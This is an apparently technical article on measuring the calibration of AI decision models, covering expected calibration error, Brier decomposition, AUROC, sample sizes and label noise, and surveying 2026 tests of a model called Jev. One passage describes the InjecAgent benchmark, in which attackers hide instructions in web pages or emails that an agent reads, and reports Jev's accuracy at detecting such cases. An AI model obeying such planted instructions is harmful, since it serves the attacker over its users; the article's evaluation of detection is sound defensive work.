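It also matters which field the tester reads. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of Jev and the open-weight model Laya, gives the formula for Jev's confidence field as (k × top probability − 1) / (k − 1), where k is the number of options. With three options, a top probability of 0.90 becomes a confidence of 0.85. A tester who compared that field with accuracy would therefore find a gap of 5 points in a perfectly calibrated model. (Spring's live run doesn't quite fit this formula, so developers should check it on their own requests.)

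### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester groups answers by their stated probability and plots the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each group, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few cases.

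The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size:

```
ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average probability|
```

Take 1,000 answers in three groups:

| Answers | Stated probability | Share right | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
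| 100 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The ECE is 0.024 + 0.018 + 0.002 = 0.044, so the stated probabilities are off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The formula drops the sign of each gap. Here the model is overconfident in the two larger groups and slightly underconfident in the smallest, but a model that is underconfident in every group could have the same ECE.

A model can be underconfident even when all its answers are right. In *TypedBench* (2026), the decision model Kev-9B chose the right queue for every support ticket but had a calibration error of 0.10, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, so its probabilities must have been too low. A company that sends answers with confidence below 0.95 to human reviewers could pay them to check many correct answers.

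### How the choice of groups changes the result

Real scores take many values, so the tester has to choose how to group them, and that choice changes the ECE even when the model and its answers stay the same. Merging the two smaller groups in the table gives 400 answers with an average probability of 0.75, of which 71% were right, and lowers the ECE from 0.044 to 0.040. Suppose the 600 answers at 0.95 were actually 300 at 0.97, of which 88% were right, and 300 at 0.93, of which 94% were right. Splitting them into two groups, while keeping the smaller groups separate, raises the ECE from 0.044 to 0.050. Merging groups never raises the ECE, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another.

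*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) pools 279,925 answers from 22 datasets to get one ECE for Jev's choice questions. A pooled figure like this can be low even if the model is overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others, because the errors can cancel. Reports of ECE should also state the question type, since the ECE in the same paper was six times as high for yes/no questions in an emotion-labelling task.

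Small groups cause the opposite problem, because chance alone moves the share of right answers away from the stated probability, and every such deviation adds to the ECE. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 answers and 15 groups of equal width, and the ECE was systematically large. With ten groups of 20 answers and a true accuracy of 80% in each, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 answers per group, it would be about 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore have an ECE of 0.05 on a few hundred tickets.

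Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when every group contained the same number of answers. To test whether the bias leads to bad decisions, they used ECE to pick the best of three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. The usual version of ECE, with 15 equal-width groups, led to the same choice as a more careful estimate for three of the ten classifiers, while a version they designed did so for seven.

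According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate squared calibration error without some assumption about how accuracy varies with the score. Jev is a partial exception because it returns so few different values. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities have only two decimals, which TypeSafe's documentation doesn't mention. A tester with enough data can therefore treat each value as its own group. But two decimals are too coarse for some uses at the top of the scale. If Jev rounds in the ordinary way, 1.00 covers everything from 0.995 up, so a shop that can tolerate only one wrong refund in 1,000 has no score to use as its threshold.

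### Errors near the threshold

The most serious weakness of ECE for agent workflows is that it averages over all scores, while the code's behavior depends only on whether a score clears the threshold. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 950 of 1,000 tickets, all scored below 0.95. The other 50 are scored 0.96, and the model is right on 70% of them. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.26 = 0.013, which looks excellent. But with a threshold of 0.95, the shop acts automatically on only those 50 tickets, and 15 of the 50 refunds are wrong.

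Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group and would be 0.26 here. It would reveal this problem, but it would be just as high if the same gap occurred in a group of low scores that the code always escalates. It is also very sensitive to chance when a group is small.

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes measuring calibration error relative to what the user gains or loses from each decision. A simple version is enough for the refund rule. The developer compares the average score of only the tickets above the threshold with the share of those tickets that were right. In the earlier example, where the 600 answers at 0.95 were two groups, the tickets above 0.95 had an average score of 0.97 and 88% were right, so the shop would expect 3 wrong refunds in 100 and get 12.

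### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score can be used to test a model as well as to penalize errors during training, and calculating it doesn't require grouping the answers. For the 1,000 answers in the table, the score is 0.1325.

Two versions of the score are in use, and their values aren't comparable. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) applies the score to the top answer only. Brom adds up the squared differences for all options. If a model gives billing 0.60, shipping 0.30 and technical 0.10, and billing is right, the penalty is 0.16 in the first version and 0.26 in the second.

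A Brier score of 0.1325 doesn't show how much of the error is due to poor calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

```
Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty
```

Each part has its own calculation, shown here with the numbers from the table:

- Calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps. This is 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.3 × 0.06² + 0.1 × 0.02² = 0.0021.
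- Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracy differs from the overall accuracy, which is 83%. This is 0.6 × (0.91 − 0.83)² + 0.3 × (0.74 − 0.83)² + 0.1 × (0.62 − 0.83)² = 0.0107. It lowers the score, because a model that separates easy cases from hard ones is more useful.
- Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency of the outcomes. This is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411.

The Brier score is 0.0021 − 0.0107 + 0.1411 = 0.1325. Perfect calibration would only reduce it to 0.1304, so two models with nearly the same Brier score can differ a lot in calibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that scores of this kind don't measure calibration directly.

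Uncertainty makes up most of the Brier score, so comparing scores between tasks is misleading. If 2% of tickets are fraudulent, a model that returns 0.02 for every ticket gets a Brier score of 0.0196 without identifying any fraud. A model's score should instead be compared with the uncertainty on the same task. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its calibration error, which means it scores better than a model that always returns the overall frequency. The model in the table meets this condition, with a Brier score of 0.1325 against an uncertainty of 0.1411.

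*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that the same kind of split works for every proper scoring rule, including log loss, and for any number of options. The exact form of the terms is still in dispute, according to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), and so are their names. Meteorologists call the first part "reliability", although a lower value is better. Bröcker gives "sharpness" as another name for resolution, while *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses it for uncertainty minus resolution.

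### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

A model that always outputs the base rate is calibrated but has no resolution. It is useless as a gate because every ticket gets the same score, so any threshold lets through all of them or none.

Conversely, badly calibrated scores can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 60% of tickets and gives every right answer a score of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.97. Its ECE is 0.39, and a shop with a threshold of 0.95 would act on every mistake. A threshold of 0.98 would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the developer would need labelled cases to find it, not just the scores.

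Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. If three right answers score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 and two wrong ones score 0.80 and 0.60, there are six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Halving all five scores would ruin their calibration and leave the AUROC at 0.83. (On yes/no questions, some testers instead compare cases where yes is correct with cases where no is correct. That is a different number with the same name.)

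Cook and Song show how far the two properties can diverge. They compared ways of getting confidence scores from LLMs on five classification datasets. These are averages over nine models:

| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Brier score (top answer) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| Written by the model after its answer, on a five-step scale | 0.150 | 0.202 | 0.636 |
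| Token probabilities of the whole label | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.764 |

Accuracy was about 72% with all three methods, so the differences come from the confidence scores. The written scale has better ECE and Brier scores but ranks answers much worse than token probabilities do. The scale's small number of steps explains little of this gap, because a percentage the model wrote after its answer reached an AUROC of only 0.658. For a gate, token probabilities are probably the better starting point. A developer can correct poorly calibrated probabilities with labelled cases, but a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve the ranking.

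A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a confidence threshold will screen out wrong answers effectively. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones have the highest scores while the other 90 have the lowest, the AUROC is 0.90. But if a workflow acts only on the 100 highest-scoring answers, 10 of them are wrong, the same error rate as 100 random answers would have on average.

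### How many labelled answers a test needs

Every one of these measures requires cases for which somebody has established the right answer. The number depends on how precisely the developer wants to know the accuracy in a group. The usual approximation for a 95% interval of plus or minus m is

```
n = 1.96² × a × (1 − a) / m²
```

where a is the accuracy. For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02², or about 456 labelled answers. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many, about 1,825. At an accuracy of 80%, even the 2-point margin takes about 1,537.

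These numbers are for one group, so if only a tenth of the shop's tickets score above 0.95, a random sample needs about 4,560 tickets to include 456 of them. The developer can save work by drawing more tickets from the score groups that matter, as long as the choice within each group is random and the ECE weights each group by its share of real traffic. The sample also has to include tickets that the code handles automatically, which nobody would otherwise review. Near-identical tickets, such as 50 complaints about the same outage, provide less information than the formula assumes.

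In the earlier table, the interval for the 600 answers at 0.95 is about 89% to 93%, so the model is almost certainly overconfident there. The interval for the 300 answers at 0.80 is 69% to 79%, which just excludes the 80% expected of a calibrated model. The interval for the 100 answers at 0.60 extends more than 9 points either way, so the 2-point gap there could easily be due to chance.

The approximation fails when there are few or no errors. If all 100 answers in a test are right, the formula gives a margin of zero, but an error rate of 3% would still produce a perfect result about once in 20 tests. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same assurance, a developer needs about 300 answers with no mistakes.

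### Wrong labels, disputed labels and labels from other models

More data doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose a yes/no model states 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, but reviewers mislabel 3% of tickets at random. The measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or 92.3%. The model is perfectly calibrated but appears overconfident by nearly 3 points, which is more than the margin of error the developer wanted from labelling 456 answers. A score of 0.99 can't appear calibrated against these labels, because even a model that is always right would match only 97% of them.

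Developers can look for bad labels by rechecking the cases where the model confidently disagrees with the reviewer. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) finds that this search works better with a calibrated model. But rechecking only disagreements favors the model in a later test, because it removes labels that wrongly counted against the model and keeps any errors that the model and the reviewer share.

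When reviewers disagree about the right answer, measured calibration depends on how the cases are labeled. If a refund policy is vague and 7 out of 10 reviewers would approve a certain kind of ticket, a model that returns 0.70 is calibrated when one randomly chosen reviewer labels each ticket. When all ten vote and the majority decides, the label is always yes, and the model appears underconfident by 30 points. Before choosing how to label, the developer has to decide whether the score should predict one reviewer's decision or the shop's final ruling.

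Many tests use another model instead of human reviewers to judge answers. TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks, according to Tang and Zheng, and instead compares Jev with the average answer of two frontier models. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses a judge model to decide whether an agent completed its task, because a program can't simply match free-text answers against a key. Labels like these measure agreement with a model. Suppose a decision model is right on 90% of tickets, and the labelling model makes the same mistake on half of the rest and is otherwise correct. The measured accuracy is 95%, so a stated confidence of 0.95 looks calibrated even though the true error rate is 10%, twice what that confidence implies. If the labelling model instead makes mistakes on tickets the decision model gets right, the measured accuracy is too low. The developer can't tell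 which applies unless people check a random sample of the labels.

Synthetic cases avoid the need for reviewers. Brom cites a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues that generates cases from written policies, so the policy determines the right answer. But real customers write messages that no generator would produce. Public datasets have real text and established labels, but the makers of decision models may have trained on them. Cook and Song acknowledge that they can't rule this out for Jev or for the open-weight models they tested. A model may be much better calibrated on cases it has already seen than on a shop's new tickets.

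## What tests of decision models have found

TypeSafe AI promises calibrated probabilities. Its home page names its training method, RLCD, but gives no measurement of calibration. Its launch post gives none either, as Islam (2026) notes in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes Jev's probabilities as trained against outcomes, but a training method doesn't establish how often a score of 0.95 is right.

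According to Tech Trenches, TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev 1.13 doesn't count reliably and loses accuracy on questions that take several steps of inference. Developers also need to know whether Jev's confidence score drops on such questions, because code can escalate a mistake only if its score is low.

Other companies' claims about Jev don't cover calibration either. When Google published a result for Jev alongside its own model, it reported the share of correct answers. A Vercel engineer claimed that Jev was more accurate, but Tech Trenches notes that Vercel published neither the metric nor the test set behind the claim. Most of the evidence on calibration therefore comes from outsiders.

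### The origin of "83% confidence, 19% accuracy"

The best-known result against Jev comes from asking it to predict rolls of a fair die. On 24 September, *The Dark Side of Jev* (AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar, 2026) put "83% Confidence, 19% Accuracy!" in a newsletter headline. Islam traces the figures to a GitHub issue that reports 400 trials. Jev chose face 1 every time, gave it an average probability of 82.9%, and was right in 76 trials (19.0%).

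Nobody can predict a fair die more than one time in six on average, so the low accuracy doesn't indicate a flaw in Jev. Its 76 correct predictions are within the normal range of chance around the expected 67. The error is the 83% probability, since the correct probability for every face is 0.167. Jev gave the same answer in all 400 trials, so the accuracy figure measures only how often the die landed on 1.

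Coin tosses give similar results. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) cites posts on X in which Jev gave heads a probability of 0.92. *Bongard* (2026), which presents a rival decision model, reports 0.80 for Jev and 0.500 for its own model. Bongard's developers chose this test, and their model does almost perfectly on it, but the posts Molas cites also show Jev overestimating the probability of heads.

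Chat models have the same weakness. In the Bongard test, four of eight chat models answered "heads" in all 40 trials, and seven of the eight answered "7" for a ten-sided die in at least 95% of trials. This might explain Jev's coin result. If Jev learned partly from the answers of large language models, 0.80 might be a fair estimate of how often such a model answers "heads". TypeSafe hasn't disclosed enough about Jev's training to check this.

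Shops get some messages with too little information, such as when a customer writes only "Where's my money?" and the order record fails to load. A calibrated model would return probabilities that match how such tickets usually turn out. The die test suggests that Jev might instead give one answer a probability of 0.8 without any evidence for it. *General Decision Models* (2026) turns this situation into a benchmark task. The model is told that nobody has checked the only clue, and it has to give the probability of each label on a hidden ticket.

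Jev was also overconfident on two tasks where the answer exists but is hard to get from the text. One is model routing, in which the agent decides whether a request needs an expensive model or a cheap one can handle it. The answer depends on what the two models can do, which the request may not show. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), Jev answered "cheap" for 99.5% of requests and was right half the time, no better than guessing. Its ECE was 0.477, which implies an average confidence of about 0.98.

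The other task, which Tech Trenches describes, was to decide whether a random logical formula could be satisfied, which usually requires searching through many combinations. Jev called every formula satisfiable. The true share of satisfiable formulas ranged from none to all, but Jev's average probability varied by only 0.026. A threshold can't catch errors like these, because the score is about the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

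### Calibration on ordinary text

Jev does much better when the text contains the answer. The largest test is *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, by Tobias Deußer and three colleagues at the University of Bonn, the Lamarr Institute and Fraunhofer IAIS, one of whom also works at the company Accura AI Labs. They sent 346,009 requests covering 37 public datasets to Jev 1.13.0 for less than $10. They finalized one prompt template per dataset before the test, so they couldn't tune the wording to improve the results.

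The pooled ECE for choice questions was 0.028. Three large datasets supply 63% of the answers in that figure, so Deußer and colleagues also calculated the ECE of each dataset separately. The median was again 0.028, but the mean was 0.061, because a few datasets had much larger errors. These are some of the results, with two ordinary language models for comparison:

| Task (dataset) | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE | Qwen3.8-27B's ECE | Gemma-4-E4B's ECE |
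|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 98.8% | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.048 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 96.5% | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| Routing requests, 151 options (CLINC150) | 89.5% | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.243 |
| Routing bank messages, 77 options (Banking77) | 79.7% | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.267 |
| Whether one text follows from another (ANLI) | 73.9% | 0.102 | 0.092 | 0.417 |
| A similar task, mostly in African languages (AfriXNLI) | 64.0% | 0.165 | 0.142 | 0.390 |
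| Emotion in short messages (Emotion) | 58.5% | 0.279 | 0.249 | 0.401 |

Jev's calibration tends to be worse on datasets where it is less accurate. Across the 22 choice datasets, the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.83, and Jev was overconfident on 20 of them. A developer who finds that Jev is right on only 65% of a small labelled sample should expect its scores to be too high. Some of the error on the emotion dataset may come from the labels, which its makers derived from hashtags.

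The good results on old English benchmarks may not carry over to new text. Jev answers in a single step, so questions that need a calculation should be harder for it. Yet on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, it got 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions right and 91.3% of the others. Both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy questions, and so did Jev on a Chinese exam set. Deußer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, though they can't confirm it. If so, its low ECE of 0.025 on MMLU is partly a result of memorization.

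On 30 September, Islam, a data engineer at Verne, tested Jev on 1,232 messages from the Banking77 dataset. Jev was right on 79.5% of them, but its average confidence was 88.1%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.086. Deußer and colleagues got almost the same accuracy and ECE on 3,076 messages from the same dataset. Because the two results agree, a measurement mistake is unlikely, but both cover only one kind of bank message.

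Islam concludes that the confidence scores were reliable at the top of the scale but not in the middle. Answers with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Answers at 1.0, which made up 41% of the total, were right 97.5% of the time, or about 13 errors in roughly 505 answers. If 1.0 stands for at least 0.995 after rounding, there should have been at most two or three errors. Some of the errors could be disputed labels, because the dataset's categories overlap. A shop that issued refunds only at 1.0 would still have to plan for about one wrong refund in 40 until it had measured the error rate on its own tickets.

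Jev can also be underconfident. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, by Rafe and Das, compared Jev's answers about Texas police crash reports with human labels. Islam quotes a pooled calibration error of 0.0231 and a calibration slope of 1.63. The slope relates the log-odds of the stated probabilities to those of the actual frequencies, and a slope above 1 means the stated probabilities are too close to 0.5. If the model has no other bias, a slope of 1.63 means that answers given a probability of 0.80 are right about 91% of the time. Rafe and Das caution that they studied one state, one model version and one set of questions.

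Results were worse for social-science labelling. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared Jev with small open decision models on 14 tasks and found a median ECE of 0.178 for Jev. Three of the open models were better calibrated, with medians of 0.081 for decider-0.8b and Von and 0.086 for Verdict. But their median macro-F1 scores were 12 to 24 points below Jev's, so a developer who chose by ECE alone would get many more wrong answers. Macro-F1 is a 100-point measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses and gives every label equal weight.

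The same study found that the confidence an open model reports isn't always the probability it assigns to its top option. Two open models, SemIf and Nimble, reported an average confidence above 0.94 on a task about empathy, where no open model scored above 35.7 points.

### Yes/no questions against choice questions

The evidence on which question type is better calibrated is mixed. Molas reports that Distil Labs compared Jev with a fine-tuned small model and found yes/no questions much better calibrated than choice questions on the same problem. Distil Labs sells fine-tuned small models, so it benefits if Jev does badly, but it has no obvious reason to favour one of Jev's question types over the other. Molas gives no sample size or calibration figures, so it is unclear how large the difference was.

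Deußer and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. They measured an ECE of 0.028 for choice questions, 0.052 for single yes/no questions, and 0.168 when one request contained many yes/no questions to find all the labels that apply to a text. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the tasks and formulas differ. The team compared the top option's probability with accuracy for choice questions, and the probability of yes with how often yes was correct for yes/no questions. A proper comparison would give Jev the same problem in both forms and use one formula. Distil Labs' test seems closer to that design.

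Jev's yes/no probabilities were also too low in some tests and too high in others. On eight datasets with a single yes/no question, its average probability of yes was 46.5%, while yes was correct in 51.8% of cases. When each text had many possible labels, the average was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't take into account that a text usually expresses only one or two of 28 emotions.

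A shop might have the same problem if it asked 20 yes/no questions about each ticket, such as whether the customer mentions a lawyer, a damaged box or a wrong address. With the averages from the test, the probabilities would add up to about 4 "yes" answers per ticket when the true number was about 0.8. No one correction for yes/no questions would fix both this error and the error on single questions.

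### Tests on agent decisions

Classifying film reviews is quite different from deciding whether to run a command. One engineer ran the most widely discussed test of agent decisions, making about 22,500 calls to Jev across ten public datasets for an estimated $2.19. Tech Trenches summarizes three of the results.

The first test was of a gate for shell commands, the text instructions that an agent uses to control a computer. The engineer wrote 130 commands for it. Asking the model several specific questions and combining the answers in code, instead of asking for one vague judgment, cut false positives from 14.5% to 1.8%. If a false positive is a harmless command that the gate stopped, the percentages fit only two possibilities: a drop from 8 to 1 among 55 harmless commands, or from 16 to 2 among 110. The improvement is large, but with so few cases the true rate after the change could be several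 times 1.8%. Tech Trenches doesn't report how many dangerous commands got through, and a gate can reduce false positives just by stopping fewer commands.

Restructuring questions also helped an agent find the right skills for tasks that needed several. On these tasks in the SkillRetBench dataset, Recall@1, which measures whether the first result is relevant, rose from 9% to 81%. Neither this result nor the one for shell commands measures calibration.

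The third result does concern the scores. It comes from InjecAgent, a set of cases in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The engineer ran Jev on 1,105 cases and kept only the answers with a certainty of at least 0.90, where certainty is the larger of the probabilities of yes and no. Jev was right on all of the answers kept, which were about 454, or 41.1% of the cases.

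An error-free sample doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is e, the chance of 454 correct answers in a row is (1 − e)^454. The highest error rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

```
(1 − e)^454 = 0.05
e = 1 − 0.05^(1/454) = 0.0066
```

So the true error rate could be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. If an agent checked 100,000 texts a month and 41.1% of them cleared the cut-off, up to about 270 of those decisions could be wrong each month.

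Even this bound assumes that the cases are independent and that the engineer chose 0.90 before seeing the results. It also combines missed attacks and false alarms. If half of the 454 cases were attacks, the bound on the share of attacks missed would be 1.3%, and if all were attacks, the test wouldn't measure the false alarm rate. A person or another model would still need to check the other 651 cases.

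Two other tests counted the harmful cases that Jev missed, without such a strict cut-off. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 116 messages, some of them attacks of a similar kind. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught only half of the attacks but raised no false alarms. Its ECE was 0.236. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* reports that Jev let through 25.5% of harmful requests at a check before execution, compared with 81.5% for Laya, an open-weight decision model.

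*Fast Models, Slow Evidence* compares Jev and Laya at 11 decision points that an agent might use. Jev was more accurate at nine and tied with Laya at the other two. Apart from model routing, its main weakness was deciding whether a request needs a tool, and it called for one in 40.0% of the cases that didn't need one. It picked the right tool from lists of up to 50 with at least 98.8% accuracy. Jev's ECE over the first six decision points was 0.143, much of it due to the routing result. Laya's scores were unreliable even when high, since 26% of its answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong.

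Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent, which people had marked as passing or failing. OpenAI's model was best at separating passing logs from failing ones. It was also one of three models, with Perplexity's and Liquid's d1-ultra, that could catch at least 80% of the failures while being right about at least 80% of the logs they flagged. The other three, Jev 1.13, Liquid d1 and Clef-flash, couldn't do both. With only 100 logs, small differences between models could be due to chance.

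### Comparison with the token probabilities of ordinary language models

TypeSafe's claim implies that training for calibrated decisions gives better probabilities than an ordinary language model does. Deußer and colleagues tested this by sending the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, both open-weight models tuned to follow instructions. They gave each option a single-token code, such as A or B, to avoid the problem of labels with several spellings, and told the model to reply with only the code. They then read the probabilities of the codes before the model wrote anything and rescaled them to sum to 1. The rescaling changed little, because the models put a median of at least 99.7% of their probability on the valid codes.

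Averaged over 33 datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. In the pooled choice results, Jev's ECE was much lower than Qwen's (0.028 against 0.063), mostly because of the large multilingual datasets. Jev also had the lower ECE on single yes/no questions (0.052 against 0.113), while Qwen had the lower ECE when there were many labels (0.119 against 0.168).

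Training for calibration is not the only way to get reasonable probabilities. Qwen's token probabilities were about as good as Jev's on the average dataset, although instruction tuning had made GPT-4's much worse in 2023. Gemma, however, was overconfident on choice questions. Its average top probability was 0.936, but it was right 72.8% of the time.

In one dataset, the task is to identify void clauses in German consumer contracts, and only 4.9% of the clauses are void. Qwen had a lower ECE than Jev on this dataset (0.070 against 0.264), but it didn't identify any of the void clauses at a threshold of 0.5.

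*AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way to turn ordinary language models into decision models, finds that the ordinary models' token probabilities favour "Yes" over "No" and earlier letters over later ones, whatever the state contains. The comparison with Qwen used one way of setting up the questions, and another might give a better or worse result.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) compares four commercial products: Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On specialist exam questions, Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, and Luna's were too low. In diagnosing patients from 52 descriptions, Jev was overconfident, and Luna was best at giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Clef had the lowest ECE on the patient descriptions but rarely reached the confidence threshold, so it would have left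 most cases to a doctor. At the same threshold, Microsoft's accepted answers contained more errors than Clef's.

The results on 52 patients are imprecise, since an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The study also found that calibration gave the decision models no practical advantage over GPT-6 Sol, a text-writing model from OpenAI. Developers who already use a text-writing model may have better reasons to switch to a decision model in its speed and price than in the quality of its probabilities.

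### What the leaderboards measure

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) compares Jev with six language models in a table. The table gives measured figures for response time and cost, but its row for probabilities only describes Jev's as "trained to be calibrated".

*JevBench* (2026) measures coherence, or whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should sum to 1. Coherent answers can still be wrong. A model that ignored its input and gave every option the same probability would score 89.4 for coherence, higher than any real model in the ranking, but its accuracy would be 39.8%, so JevBench also lists accuracy and the Brier score. The Brier score depends only partly on calibration. The top-ranked model, Open-Jev-9B, has a slightly worse Brier score than the third-ranked model (0.154 against 0.150).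 *Bongard* also cites "JevBench results", but that paper appeared in September and the coherence benchmark in November, so the name may refer to two different tests.

*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) measures calibration on tasks that include reading charts and text in images. Jev 1.14 averaged 80.1% accuracy over 42 datasets, and its average ECE of 0.045 was the lowest of the models tested. In one set of results, Jev had a better Brier score than its close competitor JEV-27B-VL (0.159 against 0.194) but a worse log loss (0.476 against 0.445).

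One possible reason is that Jev makes some very confident mistakes, which raise log loss sharply. Rounding could contribute too. Islam found that Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0 for 6.2% of bank messages. Testers have to replace these zeros with a small number to calculate log loss, and the number they choose affects the result.

### Where the tests agree, and what is missing

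Most of the tests support using Jev's scores to rank its answers, even where the scores are wrong as probabilities. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's answers with the highest scores, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on bank messages and from 58.5% to 73.3% on the emotion task. Qwen's scores worked nearly as well, giving 94.5% accuracy on the bank messages. But more than a quarter of the answers kept on the emotion task were still wrong, so ranking helps much less when the model is bad at the task.

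*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern inside an agent. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev handled 69.1% of decisions, and 250 of those 251 were valid. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was a mediocre 0.129. Its error rate, averaged as the threshold moved from strict to lenient, was 0.019, compared with 0.145 for an agent that escalated decisions at random.

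The tests also consistently show that a calibration result applies only to the task and product tested. Jev was overconfident on bank messages and underconfident on crash reports, and its results differed between exam questions and patient descriptions within one medical specialty. Results can also change between versions. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) found that Jev 1.14 was less accurate than Jev 1.13 on three of four datasets in one group, including ESI, where it scored 39.2% against 42.6%. Most of the calibration results above are for 1.13. Deußer and colleagues published all of Jev 1.13.0's responses, so anyone can send the same requests to a newer version and compare the two.

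Comparisons with conventional classifiers, which developers train on examples of one task, are still rare. Tech Trenches notes that the ten-dataset test had none, so it can't show whether a cheap trained classifier would have done as well with the same restructured questions. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) compares eight decision models, four open text-writing models and trained classifiers. It cites an analysis by Ling and colleagues of 2,170 public software projects that use Jev, which found that developers use it to choose actions, filter content and select models and tools. Most of the calibration evidence comes from older classification datasets rather than from these uses.

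There is even less evidence on long agent runs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Jev 1.13.0 as a judge of finished answers, with a final check on 570 new pairs. The paper says it didn't test Jev inside an agent, where a mistake affects later steps. Tech Trenches looked for a public test of an agent running a simulated business over a long period with Jev's guidance, but found none.

The scores that matter most for automatic action have the least data behind them. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one refund in 1,000 is wrong, a shop would need about 3,000 error-free tickets above its threshold. That is more than six times as many cases as the InjecAgent result provides.

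## How the wording and the list of options change the probability

A decision model's probability applies to the exact question in the request. The headphones customer wrote that he "still" didn't have his money. If the shop asks "Is the customer asking for a refund?", a literal reader could answer no, because the message contains no request. The answer to "Does the customer expect a refund?" is clearly yes, and the answer to "Does the policy entitle this customer to a refund now?" depends on the order record. A calibrated model could return 0.35, 0.98 and 0.88 for these three questions. A shop that uses the answer to the first question as if it answered the third will make bad refund decisions even though the model is calibrated.

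It helps to name the part of the state that the question is about. Copes's example question is whether the `description` field contains a request to sponsor the site or newsletter, which leaves less to interpret than "Is this a sponsor?"

Changing the list of options can also change the probabilities. In the earlier softmax example, billing, shipping and technical had exponentials of 6, 3 and 1, so billing got 0.60. Suppose the shop splits billing into "refunds" and "invoices", and each gets the same score that billing had. The exponentials are now 6, 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 16, so the two billing teams get 0.375 each, or 0.75 together. For the same ticket, the combined probability of billing has risen by 15 percentage points, while the top probability has dropped below a threshold of 0.5. Jev may avoid this, because in the design Hume proposes, the options influence one another before the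 model chooses. A developer can check by sending the same ticket with each list.

### Checks that need no labels

Comparing those two lists takes no labelled tickets. The probabilities of related statements have to fit together whatever the truth is, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether a decision model's probabilities obey these rules. A developer can run at least six checks of this kind:

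| Check | What to send | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | the same request twice | the scores stay the same |
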